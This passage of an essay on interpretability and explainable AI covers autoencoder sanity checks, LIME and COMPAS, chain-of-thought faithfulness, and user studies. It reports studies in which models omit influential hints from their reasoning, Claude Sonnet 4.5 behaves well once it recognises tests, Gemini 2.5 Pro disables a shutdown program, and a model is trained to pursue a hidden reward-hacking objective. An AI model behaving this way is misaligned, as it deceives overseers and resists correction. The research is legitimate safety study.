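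Random weights scramble the numbers that represent a word, but in the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a unit that, for example, is active whenever the text contains "Tuesday". The unit has a clear meaning, but that meaning comes from the text. Heap and colleagues found that units from randomised models mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained models, units from later layers responded to a wider range of words, but the usual scores didn't reflect this difference.

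Earlier results were more favourable to autoencoders. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the scores distinguished a trained single-layer network from a random one, and they too found lower scores for randomised versions of their smaller models. In another study, autoencoders extracted much more of the structure of chess games from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models. They claim that a high average score isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found what a network has learned, but they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find it.

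In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the network unchanged. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of whether changing a unit changes the network's behaviour as intended. But one of the three randomised versions could still have learned a good deal, because it let each unit's direction move away from its random starting direction as long as the cosine similarity between the two (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) stayed at 0.8 or more. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with some direction at right angles to the start. By comparison, two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size used for one of the models, typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

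Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. They generated activity from 3,200 known components, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder reproduced 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the components, and the best recovered 43 per cent. When all components were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9 per cent of them.

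How much these results matter depends on what someone wants to learn. The biologists who found a unit for the Nudix box wanted to learn about proteins, and the unit would have been just as useful to them if it had reflected patterns in the sequences that even a random network preserves. An engineer who wants to know what a network has learned needs to compare it with a random one.

### Surrogates and the dispute over COMPAS

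A surrogate model is another possible source of confusion, because people read it in place of the model it imitates. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a small surrogate around a single case. It makes many altered copies z of the case x, records the model's output f(z) for each, and looks for a simple function g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that keeps

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

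small. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble x more closely. LIME then reports the weights in g as the explanation.

Haufe and colleagues recall an example from LIME's inventors, in which LIME marks sneezing and headache as reasons for a flu diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so that a doctor can decide whether to trust the diagnosis. They object that the inventors never defined which features would be correct to highlight, so the algorithm's output serves as the definition.

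LIME's settings can therefore change its explanation. The invented lender refuses a woman of 28 who earns €30,000 and would accept her at €36,000. If a program varies her income by at most €5,000 either way, the lender refuses every copy, and the surrogate gives income a weight of zero. If it varies her income by up to €20,000, the lender accepts about a third of the copies, and income gets a positive weight. Both surrogates fit the decisions used to train them, though neither contains the lender's formula.

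Rudin thinks that a surrogate misled the public about COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County. Its reporters fitted a regression to the scores and found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records and similar later offending. Rudin objects that this regression is a surrogate, so it could depend on race even if COMPAS doesn't. She suspects that COMPAS depends on age in a way that a straight line can't capture.

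An extreme, invented case shows how this could happen. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 10 at age 20 and 2 at ages 40 and 60. Half the members of group A are 20 and half are 60, and everyone in group B is 40. The average age is 40 in both groups, but the average score is 6 in group A and 2 in group B. A regression with a straight line for age and a term for the group will estimate that, at a given age, members of group A score 4 points higher, even though the score doesn't use the group.

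ProPublica has a good answer to part of this. Its article told readers that the COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race. Its best-known finding also did not depend on a surrogate model. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant much the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups' rates of recorded reoffending differ.

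The difference in errors shows how the score treats people in Broward County, and it matters whatever the formula contains. The regression is much weaker evidence about the formula. Rudin hasn't shown that COMPAS doesn't depend on race either, since it has more than 130 factors and some may act as stand-ins for race. Someone would have to examine the formula, or enter altered records, to find out whether it does.

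### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, often called a *chain of thought*, reads like an explanation of the answer. To test it, researchers put the same question to a model with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

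In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that when a model used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (2026) finds that this rate varies substantially between model families. In every family it covers, the reasoning mentioned hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that the rate also depends on where and how the hint appears.

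It also matters which text one reads. Many of these models produce a long working text, followed by a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counts mentions in both, across 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer:

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working text and answer | 32.4% |
| Working text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

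A reader would learn of the hint in a third of the cases from the answers alone, and in nearly nine out of ten with the working text as well. But the study searched for keywords, so it would count a working text that mentions the professor's opinion and then claims to disregard it, even though that text misstates the hint's effect.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes an account incomplete, but not necessarily unfaithful. No short text can report everything that happens in a large network. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When the researchers allowed the models more computation, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning without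 being mentioned there. It might do so, for example, by steering the text towards arguments for C.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that the absence of a hint from a model's written reasoning doesn't prove that the written steps had no effect on the answer. But for some purposes an incomplete account is inadequate. If a hiring system's written reasoning discusses April's experience but doesn't mention that her race changed the ranking, April lacks the fact she needs for a complaint, even if the reasoning describes some real steps.

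A separate question is whether the written steps affect the answer, which *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests by editing the steps. Suppose a model fills in a checklist for an essay, finds that it meets three of four criteria, and passes it, as the rules require. The verdict agrees with the checklist, but the model might have reached it directly from the essay. If researchers change the checklist so that only one criterion is met and the model still passes the essay, the verdict didn't depend on the checklist. The paper measures how often verdicts agree with the checklist before an edit, and how often they agree both before and after. A large gap between these rates means that verdicts often matched the checklist without depending on it.

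### What a control can rule out

| Control | What a failure counts against | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the network's weights | The map reflects what this network has learned, at least for this task | Whether the map highlights the right things |
| Give a probe random labels | The probe's accuracy is due to the network | Whether the network uses the information |
| Run a sparse autoencoder on a random network | Readable units are evidence of learning | What each unit does in the network |
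| Compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's | The surrogate imitates the model well | Whether both rely on the same features |
| Add a hint that changes the answer | The written reasoning is complete | Whether the steps it does mention affected the answer |

It is easy to invent an explanation that passes a control but is worthless. A program could add up all the weights of a network and use the total as the seed for drawing random dots. Changing a single weight would change the dots completely, so the program would do extremely well in a weight-randomisation test. Its pictures would depend on the model, but nobody could learn from them why the model called something a bird.

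Zhang and colleagues call a method faithful for a class of models if its explanations are accurate enough for every model in the class. One model for which the explanations are not accurate enough disproves a claim of faithfulness, but a success shows only that the method worked for the model tested. A developer who relies on the method for her own network therefore assumes that her network resembles the ones on which the method succeeded.

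## What do researchers expect from looking inside language models?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network by its internal parts and computations. Much of it now concerns language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Nobody wrote the procedures these models follow. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compares making one to growing a plant, because engineers set the conditions for growth but can't predict the exact structure that results. He heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and his essay describes what a leading developer hopes to get from this research.

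### Five aims and what would count as success

The most ambitious aim is full reverse engineering, which means recovering, in a form people can read, everything a network has learned to do. Amodei reports that Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million internal features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. One responds to hedging or hesitation, and another to genres of music that express discontent. But he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3 per cent of them.

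A list of the concepts in a model also doesn't show how the model uses them to reach an answer. Researchers have traced how some of the concepts work together. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the internal feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates one for Austin. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of such circuits, but researchers had found only a small number by 2025.

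Researchers also want to detect hidden goals or deception. Amodei wants a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a model's tendency to lie or to seek power. He argues that behaviour is poor evidence of such tendencies, since asking a model whether it deceives people is like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Anthropic wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

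Amodei also hopes to predict how models will behave, so that people can put limits on the errors they might make. He hopes to repair faults too, and imagines developers working like a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Finally, he hopes to extract knowledge from models that predict DNA and protein sequences well but whose predictions give biologists little insight.

| Aim | What would count as success | Model or world? |
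|---|---|---|
| Full reverse engineering | A readable procedure that matches the network's activity at every step | The model |
| Detecting hidden aims or deception | Finding most of the harmful tendencies a model has, with few false alarms | The model |
| Predicting behaviour in new situations | Forecasts that hold for kinds of input nobody has tried | The model |
| Repairing faults | The fault disappears, also on new inputs, and nothing else gets worse | The model |
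| Extracting knowledge | A claim about proteins, for example, that observations outside the model confirm | The world |

Some of these tests are hard to carry out. Nobody knows how many harmful tendencies a real model has, so nobody can calculate what share of them a method has found. Success at repair is also easy to overstate. Anthropic amplified the internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Changing an internal feature can therefore change a model's behaviour, but a repair would have to do so without affecting unrelated conversations.

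Full reverse engineering has the opposite problem. Anyone with the network can always produce a perfectly accurate explanation by writing down every multiplication and addition the network performs on an input. That record proves that the input leads to the output, but it is far too long for anyone to learn from.

### The explanatory view

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to explain what researchers could find inside a network beyond its arithmetic. A network that had only memorised its training examples would fail on new ones, so one that generalises must have learned regularities. People can describe these more briefly than by listing every case. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of a pendulum's positions.

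On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *explanatory view*, the structures that form inside a network as it learns such regularities already contain an explanation of its outputs, and researchers should uncover it instead of making up a story that fits the outputs. They call the ideal form of this explanation the *ur-explanation*. They concede that it won't always be interesting, since some networks rely on memorised answers or on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

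The view leads to a strict standard of faithfulness. An explanation E is *explanatorily faithful* to a model M, for a given range of inputs, to the extent that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

where xᵢ is the model's activity at layer i and sᵢ is the activity that E says should be there. Matching the outputs is not enough. Suppose a network computes a² − b² by multiplying a − b by a + b. For 5 and 3 it computes 2 and 8, and outputs 16. A researcher who thinks that it squares both numbers and subtracts will also expect 25 − 9 = 16, and she will be right about every output. But she won't find 25 or 9 anywhere in the network. If someone changes the 8 inside the network to a 9, the output becomes 18, and her account gives no reason to expect that.

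Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say when a network's activity *represents* a property, using three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activity to be wrong. Researchers can test this by copying activity from an input that has the property into the processing of one that lacks it, then checking whether the network treats the second input as if it had the property.

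### Explanations of the network or of the world?

An ur-explanation, by definition, explains a network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpreting a protein model takes a theory of neural networks and only minimal knowledge of proteins. But they also hope that people will learn about proteins from the result, which requires what is inside the network to correspond to something in nature.

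Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the *no-miracles argument* from the philosophy of science to conclude that neural networks' internal representations probably correspond to real things. Relativity, for example, makes predictions accurate enough for satellite navigation, which would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth. So the theory is probably roughly true, and the things it describes are probably real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend this reasoning to neural networks because the networks also predict new cases very successfully.

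They then apply the argument to the researchers' own explanations. If an account correctly predicts a network's activity at each layer, and interventions confirm it, it would be a strange coincidence if the account were wrong about how the network works.

The argument is much stronger when it is about an explanation of a network than when it is about the world, because researchers can test the explanation on that network as often as they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that a successful network's contents must correspond to the training data "and thus" to the natural world, but that doesn't follow. The pneumonia models predicted deaths well and still gave a misleading picture of asthma. Success on new cases is evidence that a network matches whatever produced the old and new cases, including the hospital's treatment of asthmatics. A model tested only on more records from the same hospital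 has not passed tests in conditions very unlike those it was based on, as relativity has.

Two equally successful networks may also differ inside, as the two heating models did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has only one ur-explanation, but this doesn't show which of two networks is right about the world. They mention a hypothesis that networks' representations become more alike as they improve. If that is true, there will be fewer disagreements to settle. But networks that learn from the same flawed records may make the same mistake.

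For language models, the data-generating process is people writing. If many people write that bulls hate the colour red, a network that predicts text well must sometimes repeat the claim. Its success is evidence about what people write, not about bulls. The circuit that leads from Dallas to Texas is right about geography because the training texts are. A faithful explanation of a language model may therefore be primarily a guide to what people believe or say.

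All of this assumes that people can understand what networks have learned, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters to a network's behaviour, and in its weak form, most of it. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that the principle is true and leave that to future work.

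Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the best explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it. A person who wants to steer a model roughly may need much less detail than one who wants to guarantee that it is safe. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says "There is no such thing as interpreting a neural network" and adds that one can only interpret it at a given level of precision. So even people who believe that each network contains one true explanation can't say when reverse engineering is complete enough without saying what the result is for.

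### The race that Amodei describes

In 2025, Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considers it basically unacceptable for people not to know how such systems work. He therefore urges companies and academics to put more effort into the research, and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also wants export controls on computer chips, partly because a lead of a year or two over China would give the research more time.

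On these figures, the reliable tool would arrive in 2030 at the earliest, three years or more after the systems it is meant to examine. Amodei replies that partial progress also helps, because each advance lets people diagnose more problems. That is reasonable for finding faults, since each one found is a gain. Partial progress is less reassuring when a company wants to show that a model has no hidden aims, because a scan that misses half of them can't support that conclusion.

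Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, disputed the hope that interpretability would be highly reliable, a view he had once held, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). The post at first said that Amodei had called interpretability the only reliable way to detect deception, but Nanda corrected this. After interviewing Nanda in September 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin summarised his message as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

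### Sparse autoencoders on a practical task

By then, Nanda's team had published some disappointing results. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders help with any task people already care about. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare an autoencoder's units against, and the units can look readable even when they come from a random network. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if the tool was going to serve ambitious purposes later, it should make something new possible now.

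They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to a language model. Their 4,046 training examples included harmful requests with "jailbreaks", wording meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. To test whether a detector would still work in unfamiliar conditions, they used another 3,850 examples from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and disguises.

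Smith and colleagues compared an ordinary linear probe, which reads the network's activity directly, with probes that could use only a few readable units from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar examples because those probes would have fewer chances to pick up accidental cues.

Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar examples, with an area under the curve of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect. A single unit from the autoencoder could not fit the training examples. About 20 units could, and they did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

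Because the linear probe was almost perfect, the autoencoders could at best have matched it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that a result on a task is hard to interpret unless researchers first work out how much an explanation could improve performance on it. The comparison with the probe shows that this task doesn't need an autoencoder, but not whether one would help where simple probes fail.

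Smith and colleagues don't know why the autoencoders did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may have missed the relevant ones. Smith and colleagues write that their own experiment alone would not have made them change direction, but other groups had also reported failures, including in steering models and in removing knowledge from them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had at first seemed promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say good results repeatedly "tricked" them until they looked hard for a strong alternative method.

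Smith and colleagues did have one success with the autoencoder. Among the units that best separated harmful from harmless requests, one seemed to respond to question marks. This led them to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions, and they corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. The discovery was about the dataset rather than the network. They point out that one could therefore look for such problems with an autoencoder made for a different model.

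### The pragmatic turn

Late in 2025, Nanda's team gave up on complete reverse engineering as its goal. The team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and made much slower progress than it could have. It had judged the autoencoders mainly by how accurately they reproduced a network's activity for a given number of active units. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for any particular use.

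The team now starts from a real goal related to the safety of advanced AI and chooses a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that should indicate progress towards that goal. It tries simple methods first, such as asking the model questions or reading its written reasoning. Google DeepMind recommends designing new methods only once these have failed.

In the team's main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. Researchers then used *steering*, adding or subtracting a direction in a network's internal activity that is associated with a concept. When they subtracted a direction for "this is a test", the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,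 stresses that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

The DeepMind team classifies this as using a model's internals for control rather than for understanding. But the experiment also helps explain the model's perfect score, which was partly due to the model recognising the tests. This explanation depends on the direction representing test recognition and nothing else. If it also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour directly. The team doesn't think this happened, but considers it an important possibility to check. One way is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

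In another case, researchers studied a model's behaviour without looking inside the network. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. The researchers tested this by stating in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, and Gemini then always complied. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer, so the result of changing the prompt is better evidence than the reasoning alone.

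The new programme has critics on both sides. One commenter on the team's post says he left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems years ago, and that the outcome was entirely foreseeable. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* defends the goal of understanding, and argues that if interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a network's internals, the work that wins the comparison will survive, whether or not it produces understanding.

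This is a fair warning about badly chosen tasks. The DeepMind team similarly warns that a lie detector reacting only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a test but miss strategic deception. But a task can also measure understanding itself, for instance by asking people to find something others have hidden in a network.

### The search for a planted objective

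Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised such a search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Language models often learn from a *reward model*, a program that scores their answers during training. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents that described faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these faults. It also began to exploit other faults from the documents, which it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Its hidden objective was to give the kinds of answers that it had learned reward models score highly.

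Four teams that knew nothing about this investigated the model, and three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The team that failed could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data.

The organisers fixed the goal before the teams chose their methods, and they knew the right answer, so they could tell which teams had succeeded. This is impossible when people examine an ordinary model for aims it may not have. The organisers could also compare very different methods, including some that don't count as mechanistic interpretability.

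But the three teams' success is weaker evidence for looking inside networks than it seems. A small fraction of the training data consisted of the suspicious documents, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Searching the data by meaning did work well. An aim that emerged in training without any document describing it would be harder to find that way. To learn whether autoencoders are needed in such cases, researchers would have to plant objectives that leave no trace in the data and compare teams with and without autoencoders.

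In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues applied the same principle to sparse autoencoders in their experiment with artificial activity. Because they had planted the components themselves, they could see that three of the four autoencoder designs missed most of them. Otherwise, people could have judged the designs only by the share of variation reproduced, the kind of score that misled the DeepMind team in 2024. But the activity of a real language model may not consist of separate components like these, so the test is better at exposing a weak method than at proving that a good one works on real networks.

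### Basic research and the cost of having no test

One disadvantage of fixing the goal first is that basic research often proves useful in ways nobody foresaw. Another commenter on the DeepMind post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. If they had considered only plans that seemed likely to work within ten years, they might never have started.

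The history of sparse autoencoders supports this objection. According to Amodei, the method existed in signal processing before interpretability researchers used it, and its inventors almost certainly weren't thinking about the hidden aims of language models. Open-ended exploration with autoencoders has also led to discoveries. The DeepMind team found that language models have internal features for whether they know facts about a person or thing. The team searched for these features without looking at whether models declined to answer, but steering with them affects whether a model says it doesn't know.

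The team accepts that the objection may be right, and its members disagree about how much undirected research there should be. It replies that researchers already do more of this work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and the team admits it finds it hard to tell whether too many people are working on ambitious reverse engineering.

A better reply is that a theory can be tested before anyone knows what it will be used for. Newton didn't need to foresee the uses of his mechanics, but the theory had consequences that could turn out to be false. Edmond Halley used it to predict that a comet would return around 1758, and it did. The objection therefore counts against making researchers name an application in advance, but not against making them say what would show that they were wrong. The DeepMind team's requirement can be met this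 way, since the team counts predicting the effect of an intervention as a task.

Without tests, researchers can't tell real progress from apparent progress. A 2023 paper made sparse autoencoders popular, but the DeepMind team felt that it learned little over the next six months about whether this method could make a network's activity readable. Much of the field put similar effort into the method, and the tests that led people to doubt it were not especially difficult or resource-intensive compared with the work itself.

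The team allows curious researchers to explore first and choose a task afterwards, which answers part of the objection but lets them choose a task on which the method succeeded by chance. Suppose a worthless method has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to succeed on any one task. A researcher who tries it on ten independent tasks has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent chance of at least one apparent success. If she reports only that success, the method will appear to work. She should repeat the test on new data or a new model after choosing the task.

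The team also advises researchers to aim for a first sign of success within about two weeks, and to continue past that point only if they consciously decide to. Such a deadline could end some good projects too early, and the team accepts longer periods for work such as designing new kinds of network. Someone who studies how networks learn can reasonably wait years for the work to become useful, but a company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know beforehand what its examination could detect and how often it would miss it.

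## Do people in practice confuse the model with the world?

People can misunderstand what an explanation shows about the model, for instance by taking an importance score for a probability. They can also understand it correctly and then assume the same is true of the patients, borrowers or flats themselves. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, notes that many studies test only "upstream" outcomes, such as whether people understand an explanation or find it intuitive. There is less evidence about what explanations lead people to believe about the world.

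### Data scientists and a planted error

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company models that predicted, from 1994 US census records, who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six examined a readable model of the same general type as the 2015 pneumonia model, and five examined a set of decision trees with SHAP. The researchers had damaged the data beforehand by replacing the ages of one in ten high earners with 38, the average, which is a common way to fill in missing values. The models therefore learned that people aged 38 were unusually likely to earn a lot, and the charts showed a spike at that age.

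The spike existed in the model but not among Americans. Only four of the 11 participants expressed confusion or suspicion about the ages. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the same data, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. The test could not show whether the pattern was real, because the error was in the data. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

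Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately say what the scores meant in a chart of a single prediction, and 1.9 per cent could do so for each of the two other kinds of chart. About half didn't understand the scores at all, and often mistook them for the model's predictions or the true outcomes in the data.

About half of the participants saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared at the top. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, presumably because the charts clashed with what they knew about earnings. But they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did, and roughly two-thirds of all participants gave it a favourable rating. One person who saw the unaltered SHAP charts used a claim about the world to justify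 a pattern in the model, writing that it correctly predicts higher earnings for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit.

People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Participants in Kaur and colleagues' survey couldn't explore the data themselves, and some might have been more careful at work. The survey also didn't measure what participants believed about income before and after they saw the charts, so it is better evidence that people misread charts than that charts change beliefs.

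### Advice for Tom

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, measured beliefs about the world. They asked 93 people to imagine a friend called Tom who wants a higher salary. For each of nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and expensive haircuts, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect employees with it to earn more. They also rated how strongly they would recommend it to Tom to raise his salary. The two ratings can reasonably differ. For example, someone can expect people who rent penthouses to earn more without advising Tom to rent one.

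A control group of 30 people only answered the questions. Another 31 were also told that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 were told all this and read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

The prediction alone changed how well people thought the factors predicted salary, but it had no detectable effect on their advice (p = 0.74 against the control group). The counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend the factors to Tom (p < 0.001 against either of the other groups), but didn't detectably change their views of how well the factors predict salary (p = 0.36). So the explanations seem to have convinced people that an office plant is a better way to get a high salary, without convincing them that it is a better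 sign of one.

With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed small differences. Tešić and Hahn also wrote the counterfactuals themselves instead of taking them from a model, and each person in the explanation group read nine of them in a row. Some may have guessed what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Still, the experiment is the most direct evidence here that people mistake a fact about a model for a cause in the world.

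### Beliefs that outlast the explanation

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tested whether people keep using what they learned from an explanation once it is no longer shown. In their first study, 607 people played an investment game. An investor could keep 10 units of money or entrust them to a borrower, who would either repay her, leaving her with 20, or keep everything. Investors saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. The borrowers' choices came from real people in an earlier study.

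The investors first judged ten borrowers on their own. They then judged 20 more with the help of an AI system's predictions, and some investors also saw LIME scores for the ten traits. Finally, they judged the first ten borrowers again without help, though nobody told them these were the same people.

Seeing predictions alone had no significant lasting effect on how much weight investors gave to each trait. Investors who had also seen LIME scores gave 149 per cent more weight to competitiveness, which counted against a borrower, and 59 per cent more to patience, which counted in a borrower's favour. LIME had rated these two traits most important.

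It was reasonable for investors to learn something from the model, because it was trained on 1,054 real decisions, but they gave what they learned too much weight. When the system predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, investors who saw the LIME scores refused to invest in 46.5 per cent of cases, while those who saw only the prediction refused in 21.2 per cent. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so the investors who saw the scores were in effect counting it twice.

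In the second study, 153 German property professionals estimated asking prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. They first used sliders to show how many euros they thought the city, a balcony and the local share of Green voters added to or took off the price. One group then priced eight flats with no help, another with predictions, and a third with predictions and SHAP values. Afterwards, they all set the sliders again. On average, the experts who had seen SHAP values changed their beliefs by €299, compared with about €166 in each of the other groups.

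Bauer and colleagues describe the change with a weighted average:

new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × SHAP value

They estimate that seeing the explanations raised the weight on the SHAP values by about 0.25. Suppose an expert thought a high share of Green voters added €200, and the SHAP value was €652. The extra weight would raise her estimate by about 0.25 × €452 = €113.

At the end, each expert priced one flat in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. None of them had help this time. The average estimates were as follows:

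| Help with the earlier flats | Few Green voters | Many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €4,752 | €5,231 | €479 |
| Predictions | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
| Predictions and SHAP values | €3,140 | €6,092 | €2,952 |

In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values for districts with many and with few Green voters differed by €1,265. The experts who had seen these values applied a difference more than twice as large to a city the model had never covered. The exact figures are uncertain because the averages come from small groups and the effect for districts with many Green voters is only weakly significant (p < 0.1).

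The property study shows that experts apply a model's patterns to the world, even to parts the model doesn't cover, but it doesn't show that they interpret those patterns as causes.

### Importance scores in medical papers

Researchers outside explainable AI also worry about such readings. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, a 2026 medical article, claims that people often take a model's important features to be causes of disease, and that authors may describe them that way without realising it. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers do this. The systematic review *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* comes closest, but it covers overstatement more broadly, including strong wording and abstracts that don't match the main text.

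*Data-Driven Identification of Factors That Influence the Quality of Adverse Event Reports* is a clear example of causal wording. The study applied interpretable machine learning to reports of suspected side effects of medicines. It was observational and exploratory, and set no hypotheses in advance, yet its stated aim was to identify "factors influencing report quality". Suppose, hypothetically, that reports sent through a particular online form are more complete. The form may prompt people for details, or careful people may prefer that form. Giving everyone the form would improve the reports only if the form itself causes them to be more complete.

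A causal word in a title doesn't prove that anyone drew a causal conclusion, and some terms are ambiguous. According to *Decoding the genomic symphony*, a review of research on brain disorders, researchers often use methods like SHAP to identify new risk factors. In medicine, a "risk factor" can be a cause of a disease or merely something more common among people who get it. Anyone counting mistaken papers would have to decide which meaning each paper uses.

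Some papers are unclear about whether their explanations describe the model or the world. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a 2026 study of patients with bleeding in the brain, has a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis", but the same section cautions that SHAP measures importance within the model and "does not infer causality".

Other papers are more careful. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a 2026 study of fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP score for embryo quality is no evidence that changing it would change the chance of a live birth. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a 2026 study of people taking a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, notes that influential features may only be markers of how ill a patient is. A few sentences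 later, it suggests that such methods may help doctors optimise treatment, although it calls this use exploratory. Optimising a treatment usually requires knowing what it does, so a reader could easily forget the warning.

### Possible reasons for the confusion

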